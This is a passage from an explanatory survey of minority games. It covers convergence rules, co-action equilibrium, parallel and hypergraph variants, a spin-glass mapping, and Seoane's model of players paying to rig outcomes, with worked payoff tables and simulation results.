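In round 4, Ana and Ben are indifferent, so the bias keeps them on the right. Both remembered rounds are now identical, so no other belief is possible and play stays there. The players could have formed different beliefs. In round 4, for example, Ana could have expected Cleo to return to the right and moved left herself. But from any starting point, play has some chance of locking into an even split within a few rounds, so it eventually does. Kets and Voorneveld prove this for any odd number of players, and add that players only need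 to remember their own choices and how many others made the same choice.

This rule solves the selection problem in that play ends at one even split, but which split it reaches is random, and the players who lose in that split keep losing.

### Winners stay, losers switch

In physicists' models, players reach an even split much faster when they can randomize and see how many people chose each side. Sasidevan (2013), in *Studies in statistical physics*, describes a rule in which winners stay put and each loser switches with a probability that depends on the size of the imbalance.

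Suppose 2,001 players split 1,101 to 900. For an even split, about 100 of the 1,101 losers must move, so each switches with a probability of about 9%. The number who move is typically off by about 10, so the excess is about 10 in the next round and about 3 in the one after. Because each round reduces the excess to roughly its square root, the number of rounds needed grows only as log log N, which barely increases with the number of players, N.

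*Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (2011) argues that this kind of rule is also stable against individual cheaters. While the imbalance is large, the switching probability can make staying and moving equally attractive to each loser, so nobody gains by ignoring the rule.

The argument fails at 1,001 to 1,000, because no positive switching probability leaves the losers indifferent any longer. If everyone else stays, their best reply is to stay too. Sasidevan calls this a trapping state. To escape it, the original version made all the players switch with a small probability whenever they reached such a split. In one simulation with 2,001 players, about 32 would move in each reset. The resets share out the wins, but Sasidevan calls them ad hoc, since the players' own interests don't explain why they would switch.

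### Co-action equilibrium

Sasidevan and Dhar blamed the trap on Nash equilibrium's assumption that when one player changes plan, the others keep theirs. Suppose Ana and Ben are on the left, and Cleo is on the right and will stay there. Ana wins the next round only if she stays and Ben leaves, so staying is better for her whatever the chance that Ben leaves. Ben reasons the same way, so both stay and keep losing, and Sasidevan and Dhar write that no other advice could do worse for a loser.

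In their alternative, called co-action equilibrium, Ana assumes that Ben will choose the same switching probability as she does because he is equally rational and in the same position. If that probability is p, her chance of winning the next round is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Ana and Ben use the same probability but toss separate coins, so they may still make different choices.

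*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) extends the idea to symmetric games in general. In a single round of the minority game, all players start in the same position, so each should choose by tossing a fair coin, which is also a Nash equilibrium. In repeated play, the idea and Nash equilibrium lead to different strategies once the previous round has divided the players into winners and losers.

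Sasidevan and Dhar's players also care about later rounds. They maximize

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\lambda^{\tau}\,W(\tau+1)$$

where W(τ + 1) is the chance of winning τ + 1 rounds from now. The discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the next round counts. At λ = 0.9, a win ten rounds after the next one counts about a third as much. The table gives values for three players, calculated from Sasidevan and Dhar's exact solution. The lone winner always stays.

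| Discount factor, λ | Chance that each loser switches | Winners per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Impatient losers switch often, which sometimes puts all three players on the same side. Patient losers switch less often, so an even split lasts longer, but they still switch, so the winner changes over time. As λ approaches 1, each player's share of wins approaches one third, the same share they would get by taking turns.

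With five players, the two winners also have to decide whether to stay. If the winners stayed and the three losers cared only about the next round, each loser would switch with probability 0.42. But then the chance that no loser moved would be only 19%, and the winners would do better by moving themselves. As a result, Sasidevan and Dhar found, players on both sides toss coins when λ is below 0.195. They could all do better if the losers switched less and the winners stayed, but neither side can trust the other to do so.

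When patience is between 0.195 and 0.737, the losers switch less often than they would like so that the winners will stay put. Within this range, more patience makes the group slightly less efficient but narrows the gap between winners and losers. Above 0.737, the losers prefer a switching rate that is already low enough to keep the winners in place.

With seven players there are four such thresholds, at about 0.47, 0.52, 0.83 and 0.95. For a large group of 2k + 1 players, Sasidevan and Dhar estimate that staying after a narrow win becomes worthwhile when

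$$\lambda > 1-\frac{2}{(\pi k)^{3/4}}$$

For 101 players this is about 0.95, or a horizon of roughly 20 rounds. The estimate assumes that large groups change their behavior in stages, as small ones do, but Sasidevan and Dhar could not rule out that large groups change all at once at a much lower λ.

### Can one player still gain by deviating?

Ana could stay put and let Ben switch. Sasidevan and Dhar reply that this means choosing a switching probability of zero, and that Ben, being equally rational, would also choose zero. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) traces this kind of non-Nash reasoning in symmetric games back to Hofstadter in 1983.

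A player can still gain by refusing to move. Suppose that in the three-player game λ = 0.9 and Ben and Cleo follow the co-action rule, but Ana always stays on the left. Ana then wins about 36% of rounds in the long run, instead of the 31% she would win by following the rule, while Ben's and Cleo's win rates each fall by about half a percentage point. If all three refuse to move, they again get stuck at the first even split they reach.

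So the reply works only if Ana's decision guarantees Ben's. Being equally rational doesn't guarantee that, because Ben chooses separately and her choice has no effect on his. If he follows the co-action rule whatever she does, she gains by cheating. Co-action equilibrium shows what players could achieve if they were certain to follow the same rule, but it doesn't give self-interested players a reason to keep following that rule.

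### Many minority games at once

The parallel minority game began as a model of people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has many sites, but each player can use only two of them. Players still want to be at the less crowded of their two sites, but others at the same site may have a different alternative. Coordination here means spreading evenly over all the sites, and researchers measure it by the variance of the sites' populations rather than by the volatility of a net vote.

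Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated three switching rules on 101 sites with an average of 21 to 151 players each. Under each rule, a player at a site with n players compares n with a reference number m and, if n is larger, switches with probability (n − m)/2n. With 60 players at one site and 40 at the other, for example, the probability is 1/6. If all 60 had the other site as their alternative, about 10 would move, leaving about 50 at each.

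| Reference number, m | Population variance | Does play freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Average population of all sites | highest | no |
| Current population of the alternative | lower | no |
| Population of the alternative at the player's last visit | lowest, at least for larger crowds | yes |

When players have current information, those at many sites can see the same quiet site and rush to it together. Under the last-visit rule, players rely on memories from different dates, so their arrivals are more spread out. With random choice, the variance in the number of players at a site grows in proportion to the average number per site, g. Under the last-visit rule, the variance falls slowly as g grows, roughly as g^−0.15, but the time needed to settle grows roughly as g^1.2.

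Outdated memories also cause play to freeze. Suppose a player left a site when it held 70 people and is now at one with 55. The old site may have dropped to 50, but the player still remembers 70 and never goes back to check. Vemula and Biswas found that some players get stuck at the more crowded of their two sites in this way, which keeps the variance above its minimum.

In *Local and global optimization in Parallel Minority Games*, Biswas, Yaramati and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this by making players gradually less willing to move. They compared four levels of information in simulations with an average of 101 players per site. The best results came from players who knew whether they were in the majority and how many people were at their own site, but not how many were at the other. These players guessed that the other site had √n fewer people and shrank the guessed gap to zero over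 time. At a site with 101 people, a majority player at first switches about 5% of the time and eventually stops.

This gave the lowest variance and the most players in the minority, a better result than when players knew both populations exactly. The variance fell as t^(−1/3), where t is the length of the schedule, so halving the variance takes a schedule eight times as long.

Freezing can also be the best outcome, if there is room for everyone. Tyagi, Biswas and Chakraborti (2025), in *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game*, simulated 500 sites with about one player each. At or below one player per site, everyone can have a site to themselves and nobody has a reason to move. Above that density, crowding grew almost in proportion to the excess when players compared their two sites, and as about the 0.75 power of the excess when they compared their site with the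 average. The comparison players make therefore seems to affect how crowding begins. The paper also claims that the two-site rule belongs to a standard class of freezing transitions, but this is less certain because the exponents fitted to the rule's timing (0.5 and 2) differ from those the paper lists for that class (1 and 1).

### The spin-glass account

Tyagi, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game*, rewrote the problem in the language of spin glasses. Let s be +1 if a player is at the first of their two sites and −1 if they are at the second. Apart from a constant, the sum of squared deviations from an equal population at every site is then

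$$E=\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i$$

J is zero if two players have no site in common, ±1/4 if they share one and ±1/2 if they share both. Its sign shows whether equal or opposite values of s would put them at the same site. h reflects how many players have each site as an option. In the simplest case, Ana, Ben and Cleo choose between the same two sides. Every J is then 1/2, so each pair would do best to choose differently, but with only two sides, at least two of the three players must choose the same one. Physicists call this conflict frustration.

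Frustration can leave players in an arrangement that no single move improves. Suppose sites X, Y and Z hold 3, 2 and 1 players. One player at X could move to Y and one at Y could move to Z, but nobody at X can go directly to Z. Either move alone doesn't help because it only swaps the sizes of two neighboring crowds. If both players moved, every site would have 2.

Tyagi and colleagues use such local minima to explain why play freezes. This doesn't fit the last-visit rule well, since some of its frozen players could improve their position by moving and stay only because their memories are out of date. Finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass is hard in general, but the parallel game produces only a special kind of spin glass, so the mapping doesn't show that the best arrangement is hard to compute. A planner who knew everyone's options could find it efficiently by looking for chains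 of moves like the one from X to Z, but the players have difficulty because they cannot see or arrange these chains.

In simulations with 101 sites, Tyagi and colleagues also found that the energy settled much sooner than the variance under the last-visit rule, but did not explain why. If the mapping is exact, energy and variance differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so they must settle at the same time. The discrepancy probably comes from how the two were calculated or plotted.

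### Overlapping groups

In *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (Zhu and Meng, 2026), groups overlap instead of sites. Each player belongs to d groups of k members, each group is a separate minority game, and the player makes one choice that counts in all of them. The players are the usual adaptive agents with two response tables, which they score by the results in their own groups.

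Zhu and Meng's theory predicts that the critical information ratio is

$$\alpha_c=\frac{2d(k-1)}{k^2}$$

With three groups per player, this gives 1.33 for groups of three, 0.96 for groups of five, 0.50 for groups of 11 and 0.12 for groups of 51. The formula applies only when groups are much smaller than the population. For a single group containing everyone, it gives nearly zero instead of the known value of 0.337.

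Their own simulations don't support the theory. Converted to the scale used here, volatility stayed close to 1, the value for coin-tossing, in groups of three, five and 11, with no sharp change near the predicted points. It differed from the theoretical curves by an average of 0.48, 0.43 and 0.38 respectively. Groups of 51 did better than coin-tossing when α was small, but still differed from the theory by 0.28.

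One possible reason, which Zhu and Meng mention, is that players try to balance their own groups, while volatility measures the balance of the whole population. Each player's impact on the outcome may matter too, because a player in a group of three casts a third of the votes.

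## Paying to rig the outcome: how cost and population size change the payoffs

In all the games so far, players take the rule for winning as given. In Seoane's model, they can pay to influence it. Seoane has in mind economies where people use publicity, bribes or threats to tilt the game in their favor. Players have reason to coordinate on an even split if nobody pays, but are drawn toward coordinating on a consensus if someone does.

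### The rules of one game

Each player picks a side and decides whether to pay C_R to rig the game for that side. The side with more payers wins, however many non-payers are on the other side. A coin toss settles ties, including when nobody pays. Players on the winning side split a prize, b, equally. Nobody gets their payment back, and if the winning side is empty, nobody gets the prize.

The smaller side always wins in Challet and Zhang's game, but in Seoane's game, without rigging, each side wins half the time regardless of its size. Players on the smaller side still benefit because they share the prize, b, with fewer people. On a side with m members, each player gets b/m half the time, so their average payoff is b/(2m).

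This makes the incentive to join the minority weak when the sides are nearly equal. If 101 players split 50–51, each minority player averages b/100 and each majority player b/102, a difference of 2%. Under Challet and Zhang's rule, only the minority players would get anything. The incentive is strong only when the split is lopsided. A player alone on one side averages b/2, a hundred times as much as each of the other 100. Li and colleagues also tried a rule in which winners share a fixed prize, but in their game the smaller side still won every round.

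The average payoff, b/(2m), falls with each extra member and is the same for both sides. Kets and Voorneveld assumed these conditions, so if rigging costs too much for anyone to consider, the equilibria are the ones they found for the game without rigging, including every even split.

An even split is still fairer than a lopsided one, but it no longer benefits the group as a whole. As long as each side has at least one member, someone collects the prize, whether the players split 50–51 or 1–100. The prize can go unclaimed only when everyone picks the same side and nobody rigs the outcome, in which case the winning side is empty half the time. Any money that players spend on rigging a divided game is therefore a loss to the group.

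### Two players

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only players. If they are on the same side and neither pays, their side wins half the time and they share the prize, so each averages b/4. If they are on opposite sides and neither pays, each wins the whole prize half the time and averages b/2. If only Ana pays, her side always wins, and she keeps the whole prize unless Ben is on her side and shares it. If both pay, each averages b/2 before the cost, because they share a certain win when they are on the same side and their payments cancel out when they are on opposite sides.

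| | Same side (Ana, Ben) | Opposite sides (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | b/4, b/4 | b/2, b/2 |
| Only Ana pays | b/2 − C_R, b/2 | b − C_R, 0 |
| Both pay | b/2 − C_R, b/2 − C_R | b/2 − C_R, b/2 − C_R |

When Ana and Ben are on opposite sides and neither pays, Ana can change her average payoff from b/2 to b − C_R by paying to rig the outcome. She gains if C_R is less than b/2, and the same is true for Ben. Choosing opposite sides without paying is therefore an equilibrium only if C_R is at least b/2.

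At a lower price, the players chase each other. With a prize of 8 and a rigging cost of 1, and with each player in turn making their best move, it goes like this:

| Move | Ana | Ben | Average payoffs (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | right | 4, 4 |
| Ana pays | left, pays | right | 7, 0 |
| Ben joins her | left, pays | left | 3, 4 |
| Ana crosses and keeps paying | right, pays | left | 7, 0 |
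| Ben joins her again | right, pays | right | 3, 4 |

Ben is a free rider who pays nothing and earns more than Ana whenever he catches up with her. Seoane describes this as a cycle between minority and majority arrangements. Ana wants the two of them apart and Ben wants them together, as in the game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

No other combination of pure choices is an equilibrium at a price below b/2. If both players pay, either can stop paying, choose the other's side and get b/2 for free. If neither pays and they are on the same side, either gains by switching sides.

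### How often both players pay

If Ana and Ben choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other's choice, and they have to randomize. The following calculation uses only the payoffs in the first table, but it is not Seoane's. Suppose the prize is 8, and Ben chooses his side by tossing a fair coin and pays with probability p, whichever side he is on.

If Ana doesn't pay, she averages 3 when Ben doesn't pay either, because she gets 2 if they are on the same side and 4 if they are not. When Ben pays, she averages 2, because she gets 4 if she happens to be on his side and nothing otherwise. If Ana pays, she averages 6 before the cost when Ben doesn't pay and 4 when he does. Her two options are therefore worth

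$$\text{not paying: } 3-p \qquad\qquad \text{paying: } 6-2p-C_R$$

and paying is better when C_R is below 3 − p. Rigging is worth 3 points to Ana if Ben never pays but only 2 if he always does, since his payments often cancel hers or secure a win that she could have shared for free.

This gives a symmetric equilibrium for every value of C_R. If C_R is 3 or more, neither player rigs. If C_R is 2 or less, both always rig. If C_R is between 2 and 3, each player rigs with probability 3 − C_R, which leaves the other indifferent between rigging and not rigging.

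| Rigging cost | Chance that each player pays | Average prize collected | Average spending, both players | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 8 | close to 0 | close to 4 |

As the price falls from 3 to 2, both players end up worse off, because they pay more often and much of what they spend only offsets the other's payment. Once both pay every time, further price cuts save them money, but they are better off than without rigging only if the price is below 1. This gain is possible because someone always claims the prize when at least one player pays, whereas two players who toss coins and don't pay leave it unclaimed a quarter of the time.

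When rigging costs between 3 and 4 points, nobody rigs in this equilibrium. Rigging gains Ana 4 points if the players are on opposite sides but only 2 if they are on the same side, and she doesn't know which side the other player is on. A player who knew that the other was on the opposite side would rig.

The coin tosses still matter when both players always pay. A player who pays does equally well on either side against another payer, but if Ben favored the left, Ana could stop paying, go left herself and win more than half the time. Tossing a coin keeps Ben unpredictable, which makes free riding on him less profitable.

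For any other prize b, the two limits are 3b/8 and b/4, so only the ratio of cost to prize matters. In a commentary on the model, *From Coordination to Collapse in Rigged Economies*, Sinha (2021) objects that Seoane keeps the cost constant, when in reality it depends on the size of the economy. The objection matters because if the cost rose in proportion to the prize, the ratio would not change, and no one would start rigging because the prize had grown.

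### When only one player can pay

Seoane started from Wolpert and Grana's *How Much Would You Pay to Change a Game before Playing It?* (2019), in which a single player can buy a change to a game before everyone plays it. The change always takes effect, whereas a payer in Seoane's model may face others who pay for the opposite result.

The value of the change depends on whether the other players see the purchase. Wolpert and Grana compare a visible purchase to lobbying and a hidden one to bribery. When the purchase is hidden, the others know that the player has the option but not whether the player has used it.

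One example is matching pennies. Suppose the player who wants a match normally wins 1 point for two heads, and can buy a rule that raises this to 2. An opponent who sees the purchase shows heads 40% of the time instead of 50%, and the buyer's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2, so the buyer would pay up to 0.2 for the rule. An opponent who can't see the purchase but expects it also shows heads 40% of the time. The player can then average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the old rule by always showing tails, so buying the new one in secret gains nothing.

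In another example, two people fish the same waters, and one can pay to increase the budget of the patrol that catches overfishing. If both are fishing over the limit and the risk of getting caught is below one third, an increase that the rival can see is worth paying for because it makes the rival fish less. If the rival couldn't see it, the first person would agree to the increase only in exchange for money.

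The same test, applied to Seoane's payoffs, shows that the value of rigging to Ana depends on keeping her side secret. Suppose the prize is again 8 and only Ana can pay. If Ben can see neither her side nor her payment, he tosses a coin, and she averages 6 before the cost if she pays and 3 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to 3. Seeing only her payment wouldn't help Ben, since he would still have to guess her side. But if he could always see her side as well before choosing, he would avoid it when she hadn't paid and join it when she had. Ana would then average 4 without paying and 4 − C_R if she paid, so she would pay nothing.

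Later work varies who can change the game and why. In Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues' *Game Manipulators* (2023), someone can even collect a fee for leaving a game as it is, by making a binding threat to change its payoffs if the fee isn't paid. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) returns to many players, each of whom can change the payoffs or the available choices at a cost.

### Thresholds in larger groups

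For the first payer in any group, rigging turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. This doubles the payer's average income before the cost, so rigging is worthwhile if it costs less than the player already earns. On an unrigged side with m members, that means

$$C_R < \frac{b}{2m}$$

The limit is highest for members of the smaller side, who share the prize with the fewest people.

| Players | Split | Limit for a minority player | Limit for a majority player |
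|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–2 | b/2 | b/4 |
| 5 | 2–3 | b/4 | b/6 |
| 11 | 5–6 | b/10 | b/12 |
| 101 | 50–51 | b/100 | b/102 |
| 101 | 10–91 | b/20 | b/182 |

An unrigged even split is an equilibrium only if nobody in the minority would pay to rig the outcome. With an odd number of players, N, the minority has (N − 1)/2 members, so the cost of rigging must be at least b/(N − 1), where b is the prize, or roughly b/N in a large group. If the prize is 8 and the cost is 1, rigging upsets even splits among seven or fewer players. With 101 players, the prize would have to be above 100. A lopsided split is easier to upset because each member of a smaller minority has more to gain.

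Tossing coins leads to almost the same limit. If everyone chooses a side at random and nobody else pays, a player gains by rigging when

$$C_R < \frac{b}{N}\left(1-2^{-N}\right)$$

where 2^−N is the chance that the winning side is empty. For two players this is 3b/8, as before. For three it is 7b/24, or about 2.3 with a prize of 8, and the cost must fall to b/8, or 1, before all three always pay. At a price of 2.5, two players would therefore each rig half the time, while three would not rig at all.

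For three players, Seoane gives a different threshold, b/4, in both the preprint and the published paper, with unrigged splits remaining equilibria at any higher cost. The paper's payoff table contradicts this, because the lone player averages b/2 without rigging and b − C_R with it, and so gains whenever the cost is below b/2. The b/4 limit applies to the two majority players, who go from b/4 to b/2 − C_R by rigging. When the cost is between b/4 and b/2, the unrigged split isn't an equilibrium, because the lone player would pay to rig.

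If the prize is 8, the cost is 3 and Ana is alone on the left, paying raises her average from 4 to 5 and leaves Ben and Cleo with nothing. Ben can cross to the left and collect 4 without paying. Ana then gets 4 − 3 = 1 but would get 2 if she stopped paying, so she stops. Cleo, now alone on the right, has the same reason to pay that Ana had at first. With two players, Ana kept paying and tried to escape Ben, but with three, a single free rider makes her stop, and the next payer may be someone else.

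### Leaving others to pay

A payment benefits everyone on the payer's side, but only the payer bears the cost. Suppose 101 players split 50–51 for a prize of 100 points, and rigging costs 2. A single payment would raise the smaller side's total income by 50 points on average, but nobody on that side would make it, because each member would gain only 1 point. If the 50 members could split the cost, each would pay 0.04 points.

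Even when one player's share does cover the cost, each would rather let somebody else pay. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, describe the basic version, in which one volunteer pays K and everyone in a group of n then receives U. If nobody volunteers, nobody receives anything. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, each volunteers with probability

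$$p = 1-\left(\frac{K}{U}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

If U is twice K, each player volunteers half the time in a group of two but only 16% of the time in a group of five. The chance that at least one person volunteers falls from 75% to 58%.

Rigging fits this formula if the players stay where they are and nobody on the other side pays. The cost K is C_R, and the benefit U is b/(2m), which itself shrinks as the side gets bigger. For a prize of 8 and a cost of 0.5, the formula gives:

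| Members of the side | Benefit to each if someone pays | Chance that each pays | Chance that anyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 39% | 77% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 21% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 6% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Larger groups thus discourage rigging twice over, since each member gains less from it and has more people to leave it to.

Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the volunteer's dilemma on 252 people in Zurich. One person could steal from the others in the group, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. When all victims faced the same cost, they paid less often in groups of five than in groups of two. When one victim's cost was 25 and the others' was 35, groups learned to let the victim with the lower cost pay.

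Something similar might happen if one player could rig at a lower cost than the rest. Seoane's model doesn't allow for this. Sinha considers it an important limitation that everyone in the model can rig equally well, since the wealthy have more influence in real economies. The parallel is imperfect because a volunteer loses nothing when others share the benefit, while every free rider on the payer's side takes part of the prize, which gives the payer a reason to move away from them.

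Seoane describes the resulting conflict of interest. Non-payers want to be on the side that most payers back, while payers want as few non-payers as possible on their side.

### Consensus if everyone has to pay

If every player must pay in every round, the larger side always has more payers and always wins, so the minority game becomes a majority game.

If Ana, Ben and Cleo are all on the left, each gets b/3 − C_R. If Cleo moved to the right, Ana and Ben would outvote her, and she would pay C_R and win nothing, so consensus is an equilibrium. It takes at least three players, because with two, a player who moved away would create a tie and still average b/2 before the cost. Seoane's main text requires more than three players, but the appendix correctly requires only three.

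This consensus is stable, but the winners would prefer a narrow majority. If 51 of 101 players were on the left, each would get b/51 before the cost, compared with b/101 if everyone were there. A narrow majority can't last, though, because each of the 50 losers would gain by switching sides.

Once players can stop paying, the consensus is no longer an equilibrium. Seoane points out that any one player could stop and still share the prize, because the others' payments would secure it. A consensus with fewer payers also can't survive as long as rigging costs anything. If only one player pays, that player can cross to the empty side, pay there and win the whole prize. If nobody pays, any player who crosses raises their average payoff from b/(2N) to b/2.

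No other equilibrium in pure choices involves rigging either. If one side has more payers, anyone on the other side gains by crossing over and not paying. If the two sides have equally many payers, a payer on the larger side, or on either side if they are the same size, gains by crossing over and no longer paying. The move breaks the tie in favor of the side they join, where their share of a certain win is worth at least as much as an even chance of winning on their old side, and they save the payment. So when rigging is cheap enough to upset an unrigged even split, the game has no equilibrium in pure choices.

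The game still has a mixed equilibrium, in which every player picks a side by coin toss and the price affects only how often they pay. Volatility is then 1 at any price, so the players are no closer to a consensus than if rigging didn't exist. Seoane likens a consensus of payers to a cartel, and the temptation to stop paying to a tragedy of the commons. The payoffs of a single game explain why such a cartel would be fragile, but not how it would form. Large consensuses appear in Seoane's simulations, where players who earn enough have offspring that mostly copy them.

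## From minority to majority in a simulated rigged economy

When players are free to stop paying, Seoane's rigged game has no equilibrium in which nearly everyone chooses the same side. In Seoane's simulation, most players still end up on the same side if the prize is large enough, and this consensus is what coordination means here. With small prizes, they stay close to an even split.

### Players who inherit their choices

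Players take part in one or more separate games every round. For each game, a player has a fixed side and a fixed decision about whether to pay for rigging, which costs 1 point per game per round. Each game has a prize of b, so the total wealth from n games is B = nb.

Players never learn or change their choices, but those who earn more have more children. A player with more than 10 points spends 10 to have a child, who inherits the parent's choices, each of which flips with a probability of 0.1. The child takes one of 1,000 places at random, and any player already there dies and their savings disappear. A player whose savings fall below zero also dies. Each simulation runs for 5,000 rounds, starting with one player who rigs nothing, and Seoane reports averages over the last 500 rounds.

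Only players who rig can go bankrupt, because the others never pay for anything except children they can afford. This makes the size of the population easy to interpret. In a steady population, the births that fill empty places must balance the bankruptcies, so the rules imply that on average

$$\frac{N}{1000} \approx 1-\frac{\text{bankruptcies}}{\text{births}}$$

A population of 900, for example, means about one bankruptcy for every ten births.

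Seoane measures rigging pressure, the share of players who pay to rig a game, and how much the players disagree about which side to take. If f is the share of players on the left, disagreement is the entropy

$$h=-f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

Entropy is 1 if the players split in half, 0.81 if they split 75 to 25, 0.47 if they split 90 to 10 and 0 if they all agree. It hardly changes near the middle. If 900 players split 495 to 405 in every round, with the larger side alternating, entropy is 0.99 but volatility is 9, far worse than coin-tossing. An entropy close to 1 shows that neither side dominates, but not that the players divide more evenly than coin-tossers would.

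### Free riders and cycles

With one game and a prize of 300, hardly anyone rigs. Each side wins about half the time, and the share of players on each side stays close to one half. At prizes of 500 and 700, rigging comes and goes, and the players swing between the two sides. At 1,500, most players settle on one side, but a minority remains on the other.

Seoane attributes the swings to free riding. Suppose nobody is rigging and most players are on the right. A mutation then produces a player on the left who pays to rig. The left wins round after round, and everyone there has more children, especially the free riders, who don't pay to rig.

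Take a prize of 500. As the left fills up, each player there earns less per round:

| Players on the left | Free rider's income | Payer's income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 250 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.63 | −0.38 |

Once the left has more than 500 members, its payers lose money and eventually go bankrupt. The winning side is then random again, which favors the few players remaining on the right. Their numbers recover, a mutation produces a payer among them, and the cycle starts again in the other direction.

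In Seoane's sample runs, the population is largest when rigging peaks and the two sides are about equal. It is smallest when rigging is rarest and most players are on the same side.

The cycles get longer as the prize grows, until one side keeps winning. Seoane suggests that players with more savings are harder to drive out. More specifically, the incomes in the table suggest that payers on the winning side no longer go bankrupt, so that side doesn't lose its protection as it grows. With a prize of 1,500 and 900 players on the winning side, a free rider earns 1.67 points a round and a payer earns 0.67, so payers have fewer children than free riders but stay solvent.

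### A consensus without an equilibrium

In Seoane's payoff tables, consensus is an equilibrium only if everybody has to pay. But in the plots for one to three games, at most about a fifth of the players try to rig any one game. The simulated consensus therefore consists mostly of free riders and isn't the equilibrium in the tables.

Paying persists even though any payer would do better by free riding. This must be partly because no player in the simulation can stop paying. Payers can only be replaced, and mutation keeps producing new ones, since a tenth of free riders' children are born as payers.

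Most of these children are born on the larger side because most parents are there. Suppose 800 players are on the left and 100 on the right, and a tenth of each group pays. The left then wins with 80 payers against 10, even though none of its members gains by paying.

Mutation can support costly behavior in other games too. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) reports that in public goods games, where players can contribute to something that benefits the whole group, moderate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation even if nobody can opt out.

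Seoane's checks don't show how much the consensus depends on mutation, because even the lowest rate tested, 0.05, constantly supplies new payers. At very high rates the consensus weakens, as one would expect when many children end up on the other side.

Because of mutation, the minority would survive even if it never won. One in ten children of majority players is born on the smaller side, and those who don't pay to rig the game can't go bankrupt, so about a tenth of the population would be in the minority. Seoane takes the minority's survival to suggest that its players occasionally manage to rig the game and upset the majority, which may be true, but survival alone doesn't show it.

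### Two games and two jumps in population

With two games, a total wealth of B = 300 again leaves the players in both games split almost evenly. At B = 500, the players are no longer evenly split, but neither game reaches a lasting consensus. At B = 700, one game has a broad consensus while agreement in the other rises and falls, and the games take turns in these roles. A consensus in both at once never lasts. Rigging pressure, however, rises and falls in both games together.

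The average population grows steadily until B reaches about 750, where it jumps. It then declines slightly until it jumps again near 1,600. Entropy drops sharply before the first jump and stays low through the second, so most players already agree in both games by the second jump. After that jump, the population is larger and steadier, and more players rig.

Seoane infers that the second jump comes from coordination across the games. For example, the same players might end up in the minority in both games. But Seoane does not measure this coordination directly, and entropy calculated separately for each game cannot reveal it.

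The cost of rigging could explain the jumps more simply. Suppose 800 players are on the winning side of each game. At B = 800, a player who wins both games earns 1 point a round, just enough to rig one of them. At B = 1,600, the same player earns 2 points and can afford to rig both. Fewer players who pay for rigging should go bankrupt above each of these values, so the population should rise there. The predicted jumps are close to the observed ones, and the second would also bring more rigging, as in the simulation. Both explanations are consistent with Seoane's finding that there are more jumps when there are more games.

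### Why more games can break up a consensus

Seoane uses the number of games as a measure of how complex the economy is. Adding games weakened the consensus in each one. Entropy still dropped as total wealth grew, but it levelled off at a higher value. Seoane likens a consensus to a price-fixing cartel and concludes that making an economy more complex could dissolve cartels without anyone intervening against them.

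Seoane attributes the effect to links between games. Ana might pay to rig a game that benefits Cleo, while Cleo rigs another that benefits Ana, so a choice's success no longer depends on one game alone. Inheritance also links the games, because children copy all of their parent's choices together. A player on the losing side of a single game earns nothing, but a player who loses one game out of ten can still win the other nine and pass on the losing choice to many children.

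Sinha gives a different reason, which is that if the number of games grows faster than wealth, each game pays less and players go back to looking for the less crowded side. Prizes do shrink in Seoane's comparison, because total wealth is the same however many games share it. With B = 3,000, each game pays 1,000 when there are three games but only 150 when there are 20. Smaller prizes are probably not the whole explanation, because even when wealth is so high that adding more no longer lowers entropy, entropy is still higher with more games.

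But if the number of games becomes very large while total wealth stays the same, entropy gradually falls and consensus builds up again. Rigging pressure per game also rises with the number of games, even though each game pays less. Seoane speculates that players interfere with each other less when they can rig different games.

Adding games can strengthen agreement rather than weaken it if the new games are unimportant. In one variant, a single game paid out 90% of the wealth and the others shared the rest. With ten games and B = 1,000, the main game would pay 900 and each of the others about 11. As Seoane added games, entropy fell in the main game, so agreement became stronger where most of the money was. Average entropy still rose, even faster than in the original model, as it might if a cartel were falling apart. Seoane saw the same strengthening when the second game paid half as much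 as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Prizes drawn at random from a uniform range gave results like those of the original model.

### When the number of games outgrows the wealth

Seoane also let total wealth grow with the number of games, in four ways. The table shows what each would mean for ten games if a single game paid 50. The third row uses natural logarithms.

| As games are added | Prize per game | Total wealth | Average population |
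|---|---|---|---|
| Total wealth stays fixed | 5 | 50 | falls quickly |
| Each prize stays fixed | 50 | 500 | falls slowly |
| Each prize grows with the logarithm of the number of games | 165 | 1,650 | stagnates |
| Each prize grows in proportion to the number of games | 500 | 5,000 | soon reaches the limit |

In the third case, the population did reach its limit when Seoane doubled the starting prize to 100. Seoane concludes from these results that a rigged economy's wealth must generally grow faster than its number of games to keep supporting its population.

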